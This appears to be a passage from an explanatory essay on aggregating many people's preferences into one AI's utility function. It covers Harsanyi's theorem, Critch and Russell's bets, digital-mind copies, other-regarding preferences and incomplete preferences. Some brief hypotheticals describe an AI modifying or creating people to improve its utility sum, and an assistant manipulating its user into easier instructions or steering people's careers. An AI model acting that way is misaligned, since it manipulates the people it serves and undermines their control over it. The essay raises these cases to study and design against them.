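With the new weights, giving Alice the cake scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. The starting weights don't have to be equal, since the robot makes the same bet whenever Alice's is between 2/11 and 9/11. But if Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure of their colour, the new weights would be 0.6 and 0.4, and a robot that started with equal weights would split the cake. The bet would be worth only 18 to each of them.

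The calculation resembles Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on evidence. In the proof's imaginary setup, a hidden coin toss decides whether the robot is in a world that works as Alice believes, where only her utility matters, or in one that works as Bob believes, where only his does. The starting weights are the probabilities of the two worlds. A red cake is evidence for Alice's world, so the robot gives her utility more weight. The real robot only has to act as if it believed this setup.

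If Alice and Bob have the same prior, they give every observation the same probability, so the robot multiplies both weights by the same number. Suppose both are 90% sure that the cake will be red. When it is, the robot multiplies each weight of 0.5 by 0.9 to get 0.45, rescales both to 0.5 and splits the cake. The weights therefore stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

Critch and Russell also assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Otherwise, Alice might learn that Bob is 90% sure of green, wonder what he knows and change her mind. They leave the process of reaching a stable disagreement to future work.

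### Favouring the best forecasters

Filan (2020), introducing an interview with Critch, describes the result as a proof that a Pareto-optimal agent has to favour whoever's beliefs were more accurate. An AI sovereign would make far more observations than the robot, so people with even slightly inaccurate beliefs could lose nearly all their influence.

Suppose the AI records whether it rains at an airport each day. Ann thinks the daily chance of rain is 60%, Bob thinks it is 50%, and Ann is right. Every rainy day multiplies the ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's by 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, and every dry day multiplies it by 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. After five weeks with 21 rainy days, Bob's weight is slightly less than half of Ann's. If the two started with equal weights on their original scales, the AI now builds the park instead of the library. After a year with 219 rainy days, Ann's weight is more than 1,500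 times Bob's, although his estimate was off by only ten percentage points and he may not care about rain at all.

Bob would lose much less if he had assigned a 10% probability to Ann's view of the weather. His prior would then have given every sequence of wet and dry days at least a tenth of the probability that hers did, so her weight could never grow to more than ten times his. If he had instead been certain of something that turned out to be false, his weight would fall to zero and stay there. The rule therefore penalizes dogmatic people most, including those who are dogmatic only because they grew up with censored news.

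Bob has no complaint by his earlier standards, because he expected to gain from the bet, but he might not accept losing it. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their approach works only if the parties remain willing to honour the agreement after the AI has settled the bets.

They accept these drawbacks because they want rivals to share an AI instead of racing to build separate ones. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives the example of two nations deciding whether to deploy a very powerful AI together. If they can't agree on its policy, they may compete to build military AIs and leave themselves less time to make those AIs safe. Similarly, a couple might end up with two household robots that work against each other.

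The cake can represent what the nations want from the AI. Suppose each nation thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a race and taking everything. Each then values racing at 0.7 × 30 = 21, so both reject an AI that would split the gains and give each of them 20. If they also disagree about some future observation as strongly as Alice and Bob do about the cake, each would expect 27 from an AI that gives everything to the nation whose prediction is right, so both prefer that AI to racing.

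Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) later named this approach in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. They tested a simple agent that used the rule in a simple environment, not in anything like a government.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Gilboa and colleagues keep Savage's axioms and weaken the Pareto principle instead. Their example is a duel between two gentlemen. Each man assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling off the duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal, so he prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6 (about 83%). If each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, both want the duel, and ex ante Pareto requires society to prefer it too. But they can't both be right about their chances. If they agreed that each had an even chance, each would have an expected utility of −2 and prefer to call off the duel.

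The two gentlemen agree to the duel because their opposite tastes and opposite beliefs cancel out. Gilboa and colleagues argue that this agreement is no reason for society to approve of the duel, but they don't argue that anyone should stop it.

The same criticism applies to the cake. Alice's 27 and Bob's 27 add up to 54, compared with 40 for the split, but one of them gets the whole cake and the other gets nothing, so the actual total is 30 whatever the cake's colour. An AI that adds their utilities with equal weights could predict, without estimating the colour, that making the bet would lose 10 units.

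Mongin named this kind of agreement in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), which he wrote in 1997. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group expects foreign goods and people to sweep away the old way of life, and welcomes this. The other group wants to preserve the old way of life, and expects the bridge only to make it a little more convenient. Mongin argues that a social observer needs reasons for preferring the bridge and can get them only from the citizens. Since their reasons conflict, their agreement gives the observer no reason to build it.

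This is a strong argument against an impartial benefactor making such bets, but a weaker one against an AI whose design two rivals negotiate. The nations in the race resemble the duellists, since each overestimates its chances and so wants to fight. An AI that refuses to bet would judge their situation more sensibly, but the nations would refuse to build it. An AI that makes the bet might prevent the race, although one nation will end up with nothing.

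Gilboa and colleagues propose applying the Pareto principle only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of all the outcomes involved. Under this restriction, an AI that obeys Savage's axioms must have a utility function that is a weighted sum of people's utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Its probabilities must also be a weighted sum of people's probabilities, with weights that add up to 1. Ruling out negative weights requires further conditions, as it does in Harsanyi's theorem.

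### Which probabilities the AI should use

Averaging people's probabilities is a poor way for a well-informed AI to form its beliefs. Mongin shows this with an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose a tenth of them are white. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and the AI asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Both drew white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each answers 10%. The average is also 10%, but an AI that understands the procedure can infer from the two answers that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even.

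The restricted Pareto principle doesn't avoid this mistake. Both people give the event a probability of 10%, so the principle requires the AI to use the same figure. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) discusses this problem under the name *complementary ignorance*. People can agree on a probability merely because each lacks information that another has, and new private information can create such agreements at any time.

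Averaging people's probabilities also gives different results depending on whether the AI averages before or after the evidence arrives. Suppose Ann gives a theory a probability of 90% and Bob gives it 10%, and then both see evidence that is nine times as likely if the theory is true. Ann's probability rises to about 99% and Bob's to 50%, for an average of about 74%. If the AI averages first, it starts at 50% and the same evidence takes it to 90%. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that if a group obeys expected utility theory, updates by Bayes' rule, and meets a minimal Pareto condition and a continuity condition, it must combine its members' beliefs geometrically, by multiplying them instead of adding them. The group's utility function is still a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In this example, geometric averaging with equal weights gives 90% in either order.

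Mennen suggested a simpler answer in the comments on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. A Friendly AI could estimate probabilities more accurately than anyone else, so the Pareto principle could refer to what people would want if they knew the AI's probabilities. On this reading, the duellists' agreement doesn't bind an AI that knows their real chances. The commenter who had raised the issue replied that this probably depends on what priors are and whether people share them. If Ann and Bob disagree only because they have seen different evidence, an AI that has seen all of it can correct them both. But if they would still disagree after seeing the same evidence, the AI needs a prior of its own, which its designers have to choose.

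Pivato and Tchouante support part of Mennen's answer, because they derive the weighted sum of utilities without restricting the AI's beliefs. They apply the Pareto principle only to gambles on which people with very different beliefs nearly agree. For example, Ann may expect a hot day tomorrow and Bob a cold one, but both will think there is about a 50% chance that the fifth decimal place of the noon temperature is even. For a wide range of beliefs, later decimal places make the agreement as close as we like. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used the same idea to explain why people agree about the odds of a roulette wheel without knowing exactly how it will spin.

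The principle is that if people nearly agree on the probabilities and everyone prefers one such gamble to another, the AI must not have the opposite preference. The 2017 result is that an AI satisfies this principle exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of people's utilities, where some weights may be zero. The proof also needs at least one pair of lotteries that everyone ranks the same way. Private information can't create a misleading agreement here, because learning that tomorrow will be hot tells Ann almost nothing about a late decimal place of the temperature. The result also covers people who can't settle on a single probability and instead consider a range possible.

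A second theorem concerns the AI's beliefs. It uses gambles with only two possible outcomes, which everyone ranks in the same order, so any disagreement is about the probabilities. If the AI follows unanimous preferences about these gambles, and both it and the people maximise expected utility, its probabilities must be an average of theirs. The urn example is a reason to reject this requirement, and designers can do so while keeping the first theorem. Pivato and Tchouante separate the two theorems because they see the choice of weights as an ethical problem and the choice of probabilities as a problem about evidence.

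An AI that follows the first theorem and uses its own probabilities still overrules people who want to bet against each other. If it gives Ann and Bob equal weights on their original scales, it builds the library whether or not the volcano erupts. Ann gets 0.7 and Bob gets 0.6, although each expected 0.9 from the plan to bet on the eruption.

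## Whose utilities count, and for how much: the debate since 2019

An AI that adds up utilities needs a list of the people to include and a weight for each. *Human Compatible* (Russell 2019) brought both problems to general readers. It proposes machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences. The machines are uncertain at first what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. For a machine that serves many people, Russell turns to Harsanyi, who held that the final test of what is good for someone is what that person wants. Designers who accept this don't have to decide what people ought to prefer.

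Russell presents the aggregation theorem as a proof that such a machine must maximise a weighted sum. He adds Harsanyi's view that an impersonal decision maker should use equal weights, and mentions that the weights shift over time if people start with different beliefs. But *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) still lists decisions that affect several people among the open research problems, because of evil individuals, people who care about their relative position, and the difficulty of comparing one person's preferences with another's.

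Russell is more hopeful than most economists have been about comparing utilities between people. Suppose Alice will accept one pinprick to get one lollipop. Her choices are the same whether both matter to her by 1 unit or both by 1,000. In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons concluded that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another without anyone ever finding out. Russell suspects that people's scales differ, but not by very large factors. A machine could begin with a wide range of guesses about each person's scale and narrow it with evidence from brain activity, or by comparing lollipops and pinpricks with an experience everyone has, such as waiting five minutes at an airport.

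Each method depends on an assumption that can't be tested with the evidence. For example, if Alice would wait five minutes for a lollipop and Bob would wait ten, then either Bob cares more about lollipops or he minds waiting less.

### The robot that leaves for Somalia

Equal weights also lead to what Russell calls the *Somalia problem*. In his story, Harriet comes home hungry and asks her robot, Robbie, for dinner. Robbie replies that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. If the dinner is worth 1 unit of utility to Harriet and the same work in Somalia is worth 1,000, Robbie will stay only if Harriet's weight is at least 1,000 times that of the people it could help. Nobody would buy a robot that gave its owner no extra weight, so nobody would make one and it would benefit no one.

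He suggests that Robbie will need some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to the price she paid, or that society could compensate her when it needs Robbie elsewhere. If the robots coordinated, they would not all go to Somalia at once, so Robbie might not have to go at all. Loyalty in proportion to price would let rich people buy larger weights. Harsanyi's premises allow this, since they don't require the weights to be equal.

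Someone has to pay for an AI sovereign, though no one owns it. If the AI counted everyone equally, a country with 1% of the world's population would get about 1% of the total weight, even if that country had paid the whole cost.

### Utility monsters

Robert Nozick introduced the utility monster in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require us to sacrifice everyone to it. One reply is that no such being exists. Russell doubts that this reply is good enough, because humans are utility monsters compared with rats and bacteria, and governments pay little attention to what rats want.

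In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a 2020 draft that became a book chapter in 2021, Shulman and Bostrom argue that future technology could produce real cases. They assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, and they use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind might need far fewer resources than a human to live. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as many months of life. A digital mind might also run thousands of times faster than a brain, and so experience thousands of years of life in one calendar year.

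A digital mind's pleasures might also be stronger than ours. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made pain more intense than pleasure because an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce within moments, for example in a fire, but no single meal can improve those chances nearly as much. Engineers designing digital minds would not be bound by this history. The argument is speculative, but it doesn't depend on any one of these routes.

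Suppose an AI has 110 units of electricity to divide between ten humans and one digital mind. Each unit is worth 1 to a human and 10 to the mind.

| Division | Each human gets | The mind gets | Unscaled total | Total after range normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the humans | 11 | 0 | 110 | 1 |
| Equal shares | 10 | 10 | 200 | 1 |
| All to the mind | 0 | 110 | 1,100 | 1 |

An AI that adds the unscaled utilities gives all the electricity to the mind. Range normalisation sets each recipient's utility to 0 with no electricity and 1 with all 110 units, so the mind has the same weight as one person. Every division of the electricity then has the same total utility, so the AI has no reason to favour the mind or to feed the humans.

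The result is less strange if each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. Suppose a human's utility is the square root of the electricity she gets, and the mind's is ten times the square root of its share. The unscaled sum is then highest when the mind gets 100 units and each human gets 1. After range normalisation, the AI gives 10 units to each of the eleven.

Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that rules of this kind mostly prevent a single mind from dominating through the strength of its preferences, but raise three objections. A minimal system such as a digital thermostat might get the same weight as a complex mind. The rules ignore emotion and the other signs we use to judge how much someone wants something. They also give powerful parties no more weight than powerless ones, so the powerful might refuse to cooperate. Weights based on bargaining would avoid the last problem, but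 Shulman and Bostrom think they come dangerously close to "might makes right" and give no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable.

### A thousand copies

Range normalisation limits the weight of each mind but not the number of minds. Suppose the vacant plot can hold either a park, which the ten humans want, or a data centre, which the digital mind wants. The park wins by 10 to 1. If someone copies the mind until there are 1,000, the data centre wins by 1,000 to 10, and eleven would have been enough. Copying also reduces the humans' share when the AI divides the electricity. In the square-root example, the humans together receive 100 of the 110 units when there is one digital mind, but only about 1.1 when there are 1,000.

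Shulman and Bostrom include fast copying among the routes to super-beneficiaries. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this conflates one mind that outweighs humans with many minds that outweigh them collectively. The distinction matters to a designer because a normalisation rule that prevents a single mind from outweighing humans can still allow many ordinary minds to do so together.

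Harsanyi's premises allow the copies to share one weight between them. If the copies all rank every lottery the same way, the AI's choices depend only on the total of their weights, so an AI that gives each copy a weight of 1 behaves exactly like one that gives the original a weight of 1,000 and the rest 0. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one.

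But copies that lead different lives will come to want different things. If they still have to share one weight, the AI almost ignores each of 1,000 individuals. If each gets a full weight once it has become different enough, anyone who wants more influence can make copies and wait for them to diverge.

### People who do not exist yet

The theorem can't settle whether to make the copies, because it applies only to a fixed list of people. On a fixed list, the zero of each person's utility scale never affects the ranking, but it matters when a policy changes who exists. For example, if Ann and Bob would each be slightly worse off if a third person, Cara, were born, whether her birth raises the sum of utilities depends on where the zero of her scale is set.

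| | Ann | Bob | Cara | Total | Total if all Cara's utilities are 0.5 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara is never born | 0.7 | 0.6 | – | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Cara is born | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Lowering all of Cara's utilities by 0.5 changes none of her preferences between the lives she might lead, but it reverses the AI's decision about whether to create her. To set the zero point on her utility scale, someone has to judge how good a life must be to count in favour of creating it.

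The designers must also choose between maximising the total and maximising the average. The two always give the same ranking when the population is fixed, but here the total on Cara's original scale favours her birth, while the average falls from 0.65 to 0.5. Russell describes how maximising the total can lead to what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit pointed out that a million people with 100 units of happiness each have a lower total than two million with 99 each. Repeating this step often enough leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Russell adds that maximising the average can lead to a tiny population of extremely happy people. He suspects that some fundamental axioms are missing, and he expects the question to become practical, for example when people ask AI systems for help with climate policies that would limit population growth.

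*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* avoids these choices by using a fixed population, "such as the people alive now", with fixed preferences. Mennen argues that an AI with a changing list would give people, possibly including itself, an incentive to create, destroy or modify others to get a more favourable sum. In the town plot example, the library has the highest total, 1.3, but if the AI could alter Bob so that he shared Ann's tastes, the park would total 2. An AI that counted Bob's new preferences would therefore have a reason to alter him, while one that kept to his original preferences would not, because the original Bob likes the park least.

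The restriction has two weaknesses. It removes the incentive to make copies after the cut-off date but leaves the incentive to make them earlier, so anyone who knew the date could fill the list with digital minds the day before. A child born the day after the cut-off would count only if people on the list cared about her, and a century later the AI would still be serving the wishes of people who were nearly all dead.

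In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for counting the utilities of many more individuals. He wanted an ethics based on the needs and wants of others instead of his own preferences, and he thought Harsanyi's premises described one well. He considered their most important consequence to be that a benefit to a million people is a million times as good as the same benefit to one, so the interests of a large enough group outweigh everything else. He calls any large group that we can help a *utility legion*. His examples are the hundreds of millions of people who could each use a $5 bed net against malaria, the billions of animals on factory farms, and the people who will live in the future if humanity survives.

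Many people would resist this by valuing a million nets at, say, only 1,000 times as much as one. The theorem provides a reply. On that valuation, a 1-in-2,000 chance of giving a million nets is worth half as much as giving one net for certain, so they would choose the single net. Suppose they would decide who gets it by drawing lots among the same million people. Each person would then have a one-in-a-million chance of a net. The gamble would give each of them a 1-in-2,000 chance, which is 500 times as high, so all million would choose the gamble.

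This is a good argument for counting every member of a group once the group is included, but it doesn't show which groups to include. Karnofsky argues for including more groups separately, pointing out that earlier utilitarians stood up for women, slaves and prisoners when others ignored them, and were right in hindsight. He accepts that people may give animals less weight simply because they value them less, and thinks the controversial conclusions hold under any roughly reasonable weights. But the theorem permits very different weights. If each of a billion hens has a thousandth of a human's weight, a benefit to all of them counts as much as the same benefit to a million people. If each has a billionth, it counts as much as the same benefit to one person.

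Future people are harder to account for. Karnofsky finds no existing theory of population satisfactory, and notes that the mathematics probably fails if the list of individuals is infinite. He most doubts the fixed list and the Pareto principle, although they seem the most innocuous premises. He doesn't recommend living entirely by this ethics, and accepts that people may use it only for questions such as where to donate. An AI sovereign built on the theorem would use it for everything. Animals can't report preferences about policies such as tax law, so the sovereign's designers would have to construct those preferences. If they did this for every farm animal and then applied range normalisation, the animals would outweigh humanity, as the copies did, because there are more of them.

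### Preferences about other people

Once the list is complete, the AI still has to decide which of people's preferences to count, because many preferences are about someone else. In Russell's two-person model, each person's utility is their own well-being plus a *caring factor* times the other person's well-being. If Ann is selfish, with a factor of 0, and Bob's factor is 0.5, their utilities add up to 1.5 times Ann's well-being plus 1 times Bob's.

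If each person's well-being is the square root of what they receive, an AI with 100 units to divide gives Ann about 69 and Bob about 31. Russell says that Bob may still be happier overall, because he enjoys Ann's good fortune, and asks anyone who finds the division unfair to imagine that Ann is Bob's newborn daughter. He also claims that Bob would resist having any of her share moved to him, but in this example Bob would gain from such a transfer. His utility is about 9.7 under the AI's division and 10.6 with equal shares, so his kindness leaves him with less of what he wanted.

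The factor can also be negative, which means that one person gains purely from another's loss. Harsanyi excluded such preferences from the sum, naming sadism, envy, resentment and malice, because, he argued, goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another. Russell agrees about sadism but is more hesitant about envy and pride, which he thinks are far more common and may be essential to self-esteem. In his slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, however, he proposes to "zero out" all of them.

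Removing envy is difficult because it can be hidden inside affection. Suppose Bob cares about Ann with a factor of 0.5, but also loses 0.25 units for every unit by which her well-being exceeds his. His utility is

Bob's well-being + 0.5 × Ann's − 0.25 × (Ann's − Bob's) = 1.25 × Bob's + 0.25 × Ann's.

Dividing by 1.25 gives Bob's well-being plus 0.2 times Ann's. A man with no envy who cares about Ann with a factor of 0.2 has the same utility, so he and Bob would make the same choice in every lottery, as Russell suspected when he wrote that they would be hard to tell apart. But an AI that removes envy should treat them differently, because without his envy Bob cares about Ann more than twice as much as the other man does. To do so, it would need evidence about their motives as well as their choices.

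Exclusion also conflicts with the Pareto principle. Suppose Ann and Bob hate each other so much that each gains 2 units whenever the other loses 1 unit of well-being. A policy that takes 1 unit of well-being from each leaves both 1 unit better off overall, so both want it, but an AI that ignores malice rejects it. Harsanyi's theorem still applies if the Pareto principle covers only the preferences that remain after the exclusion. But then the designers can no longer defend the weighted sum by saying that it never leads the AI to oppose what everyone wants.

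### Weights from how people value one another

Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, openly gives up the Pareto principle and replaces it with *individual sovereignty*, the axiom that if two lotteries differ only in what happens to Ann, society must rank them as Ann does. Bob's disapproval of her diet or gambling then makes no difference. Mori proves that a society that obeys expected utility theory satisfies the axiom exactly when it maximises a positively weighted sum of people's utilities for their own outcomes. The proof assumes that nobody cares how their own luck is correlated with other people's.

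The sum therefore excludes both malice and kindness. The rule restricts the AI less when people share an outcome. If people share a single plot of land, for example, no two lotteries differ only in what happens to Ann, so sovereignty places no restriction on the AI.

Mori then uses people's concern for others to set the weights. Mori assumes that everyone cares at least slightly about everyone else and accepts each person's own preferences about their own life. Society's weight for a person is the *geometric mean* (the *n*th root of the product) of the weights that all *n* members give that person. The table uses an example from Mori in which Ann cares about all three people equally, while Bob and Cara care little about each other. The last column shows what each thinks of a policy that costs Ann 11 units and gives Bob and Cara 10 each.

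| | Weight for Ann | Weight for Bob | Weight for Cara | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's view | 1 | 1 | 1 | +9 |
| Bob's view | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | +0.25 |
| Cara's view | 1 | 1/8 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Society (geometric mean) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |

The method does not depend on the units of anyone's utility. If we multiply Bob's own utilities by 10, every weight in his column falls to a tenth, and so does the mean, so society's ranking stays the same. Mori proves that, with at least three people, this is the only rule that satisfies three conditions. First, if everyone has the same preferences, society must share them. Second, it must not matter who holds which preferences. Third, when a decision affects only some people, society may consider only how everyone values those people.

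The last column shows the problem with giving up the Pareto principle. Society rejects the policy even though all three people want it, including Ann, who would pay for it. Mori cites a 2026 result by Eden and Piacquadio that points to a problem with keeping the principle. In their model, a society that respects it largely ignores what people want for themselves and follows their preferences about others.

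Mori admits that such weights build in people's prejudices. In the table, Bob and Cara each have half of Ann's weight only because they care so little about each other. If Ann also gave Bob an eighth, his weight would fall to a quarter. Members of a despised group would count for less, and people with large families or many friends would count for more. Mori notes that range normalisation has the same defect if people's utilities include their feelings about others. If we read the rule as a description of existing politics, the danger is a reason to have courts and constitutions that don't simply follow the majority's preferences.

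The rule also protects humans less against copying than range normalisation does. Suppose ten humans and 1,000 digital copies each give members of their own kind a weight of 1 and members of the other kind a hundredth. Nearly all the opinions in the mean come from copies, so each human ends up with about a ninetieth of a copy's weight.

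## Incomplete preferences and present AI training, 2015 to 2026

All the rules for choosing people and weights assume that each person on the list has a utility function. She has one only if her preferences obey the vNM axioms. Completeness, the axiom that she either prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them, is especially doubtful. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone might prefer neither without being indifferent. If she were indifferent, adding $100 to one option would make her prefer it, but it probably wouldn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a *preferential gap* and cite experiments published in 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have such gaps.

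The procedure that gave Ann a utility of 0.7 for the library would not have produced a single number if her preferences had a gap. Suppose she takes the library when the gamble offers less than a 20% chance of the park, and the gamble when it offers more than 80%, but has no preference in between. Any utility for the library from 0.2 to 0.8 then fits her preferences equally well. If the AI gives Ann and Bob equal weights on their original scales, the library's total utility also has a range.

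| | Ann | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Library | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 to 1.4 |
| Car park | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The library ranks below both other buildings at 0.2 and above them at 0.8. Ann's choices give no reason to prefer either figure.

Preferences also change as people adapt to what they can get, learn what they enjoy or take up a new way of life. If Ann ranks the park first at 30 and the library first at 60, an AI could treat her younger and older selves as separate people. But it would then need a weight for each self, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that separating them ignores what makes her one person.

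### Filling the gaps

Gustafsson, who co-wrote the fruit proof, argued in 2022 that gaps in preferences are irrational because they can turn someone into a money pump. Suppose Ann holds a ticket with a 50% chance of the park. She has no preference between the ticket and the library, so she might swap. She can't rank the library against a ticket with a 45% chance either, so she might swap again and end up with a worse ticket than she started with. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that she can avoid this if she never accepts an option that she likes less than one she has already turned down. She would therefore refuse the 45% ticket. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that rationality does not require completeness. Thornley's reply seems sound, though an AI that governed by this rule would have to keep a record of every option it had turned down.

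A defender of the weighted sum can instead say that the AI should use idealised preferences, such as Harsanyi's "true" ones, and that these would be complete. Sometimes this works. Ann may be unsure about the library only because she doesn't know its opening hours. If learning them narrowed her range to between 0.6 and 0.75, the AI could build the library without asking her anything else, since the library has the highest total whenever her figure is above 0.4. But the emigrant may already know everything relevant about both countries. Her preferences are incomplete because she has no rate at which she would trade freedom for security, and more facts about either would not give her one.

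Idealising preferences also requires judgements that the preferences themselves do not contain. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make this point about proposals to "launder" preferences by correcting them for biases or excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction. Someone has to decide what counts as full information and which conditions distort a choice. Two designers could both idealise Ann's preferences in good faith, arrive at 0.3 and 0.7, and build different things on the plot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution, but add that some changes of mind involve no learning. If Ann deliberately takes up a new way of life, her later preferences are not better informed than her earlier ones, so the AI can't choose between them on that basis.

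The defender might finally propose that the AI pick a figure. Many decision theorists require only that a person's preferences be *extendible*, meaning that the gaps can be filled in consistently. Every figure from 0.2 to 0.8 would work for Ann, so extendibility gives the AI no reason to choose 0.7 over 0.3. An AI that treated its own pick as her preference might also try to get her to adopt it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of systems that steer people who have not yet formed a preference into careers that designers programmed the systems to regard as best.

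### A set of weighted sums

Much of Harsanyi's result holds without completeness. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) represents each person's preferences by a set of utility functions. A person finds one lottery at least as good as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. Ann's set has one function for each library utility from 0.2 to 0.8. Anyone whose preferences satisfy the other axioms, with a slightly stronger form of continuity, has such a set.

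Suppose the AI has such a set too, and finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever everyone does. Danan and colleagues prove that each of the AI's functions is then a weighted sum of one function from each person's set, plus a constant, with no negative weights. (The proof needs a technical condition, and without it some of the AI's functions may only be limits of such sums.)

The table gives the totals for an AI that uses all of Ann's functions and equal weights. The AI is indifferent between the park and the car park, which score 1 on every function, but it can't rank the library against either. If the town adds a fountain to the park, worth 0.05 to Ann, the AI prefers the park to the car park but still can't rank the park against the library.

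The AI's preference ranking may also have fewer gaps than those of the people it serves. If the AI keeps only the function that gives Ann 0.7 for the library, its ranking is complete, it builds the library, and it still satisfies the Pareto condition.

The AI's preferences can also have more gaps than anyone's, which is useful when nobody knows how to choose a common scale. Suppose Ann's preferences are complete again, with 0.7 for the library, but the designers can't narrow Bob's weight further than between one and two times Ann's. The library beats the car park by 1.3 to 1 at the lower weight and loses by 1.9 to 2 at the higher one. The park never scores more than 1, which is less than the library scores at any weight in this range, so the AI rejects the park but doesn't rank the library against the car park. But if the designers allow every pair of weights, the AI can rank two options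 only when Ann and Bob don't disagree about them, so it can settle almost nothing that people argue about.

Another difficulty is that the weight an AI gives someone can depend on how it resolves that person's doubts. In one of Danan and colleagues' examples, society combines the first person's utility with either of two utility functions for the second person. It gives the second person a quarter of the weight under one function and three quarters under the other, and still satisfies the Pareto condition.

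When preferences are incomplete, Pareto indifference alone, which was enough for Harsanyi's original equation, implies much less. Danan and colleagues describe a case with four outcomes in which the two people are never both indifferent between two different lotteries, so the condition never applies. The AI's utility function in that case is the first person's, plus twice one of the second person's two functions, minus the other. The AI therefore gives negative weight to one of the two ways the second person might value the outcomes.

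### When everyone reserves judgement

The freedom to drop functions can give the AI a preference that nobody holds, even when everyone has the same preferences. Suppose Bob's preferences are now exactly like Ann's, including the gap. Under Danan and colleagues' rules, the AI may keep only the function that gives the library 0.8. It then prefers the library to a 70% chance of the park, although neither Ann nor Bob does. The ordinary Pareto condition can't prevent this, because it applies only when everyone finds one option at least as good as the other.

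*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) adds an axiom called *Pareto\**, under which the AI must not find one lottery at least as good as another if no person does. Neither Ann nor Bob finds the library at least as good as the 70% gamble, or the gamble at least as good as the library, so the AI must leave the two unranked. The same argument covers every chance between 20% and 80%. Together with the ordinary Pareto condition, the axiom makes the AI's ranking identical to theirs, including the pairs they leave unranked.

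Kurata and Nakamura's theorem is more general. It assumes that all the functions of all the people rank some pair of outcomes in the same order. Then Pareto\* holds exactly when every combination of functions, one from each person, has a weighted sum in the AI's set. Danan and colleagues had shown that every function the AI uses comes from some combination. Pareto\* adds the requirement that the AI leave no combination out.

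The axiom does more to preserve people's doubts than to ensure that each person's preferences count. Because the weights may be zero, an AI that copies Ann's set of utility functions and ignores Bob satisfies both conditions, even if Bob's preferences are quite different from hers.

It also prevents doubts from cancelling out in a large population. If a million residents all have Ann's gap, the AI must allow for everyone's figure being 0.2 and for everyone's being 0.8, so its own range stays as wide as Ann's. An AI that instead put a probability on each resident's figure, and treated the residents as independent, would get an average close to 0.5 and could act on it. That would be reasonable if every resident had a definite utility that the AI had not yet discovered. Danan and colleagues mention this possibility as a second reason to study incomplete preferences, since data on people's choices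 may only partly identify what they want. An AI would therefore have to find out whether a gap is in Ann's mind or in its data about her, though the same hesitant answers could come from either.

Even when preferences are incomplete, the AI has to decide what to do with the plot. It can rule out any option that another beats on every function. It then needs a procedure for choosing among the remaining options, such as a vote, a lottery or asking Ann to make up her mind. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant leaves a hard choice to the person it is helping. A sovereign's designers would have to choose the procedure beforehand.

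### Agreed standards instead of a sum

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present Harsanyi's theorem as the main technical argument for giving an AI humanity's aggregate preferences. They reject its first two premises, arguing that people need not have complete preferences and that an AI need not obey expected utility theory. They see a safety benefit in relaxing the second premise. An assistant that ranks every possible future might manipulate its user into giving it easier instructions. If it did not rank futures with different instructions against each other, it would have no consistent reason to prefer the ones with easy instructions. They admit that it is unclear how to build such an assistant at scale.

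Some of their other objections apply even if the premises are true. One is that the preferences people report may not be the kind a designer wants to add up. If a company asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, most may say yes. Adding up their answers measures immediate enjoyment but leaves out the legal and moral considerations the same users would raise if asked what the model ought to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. For judgements about harmful language, they suggest giving more weight to the people it would harm, partly because those people know more about its effects.

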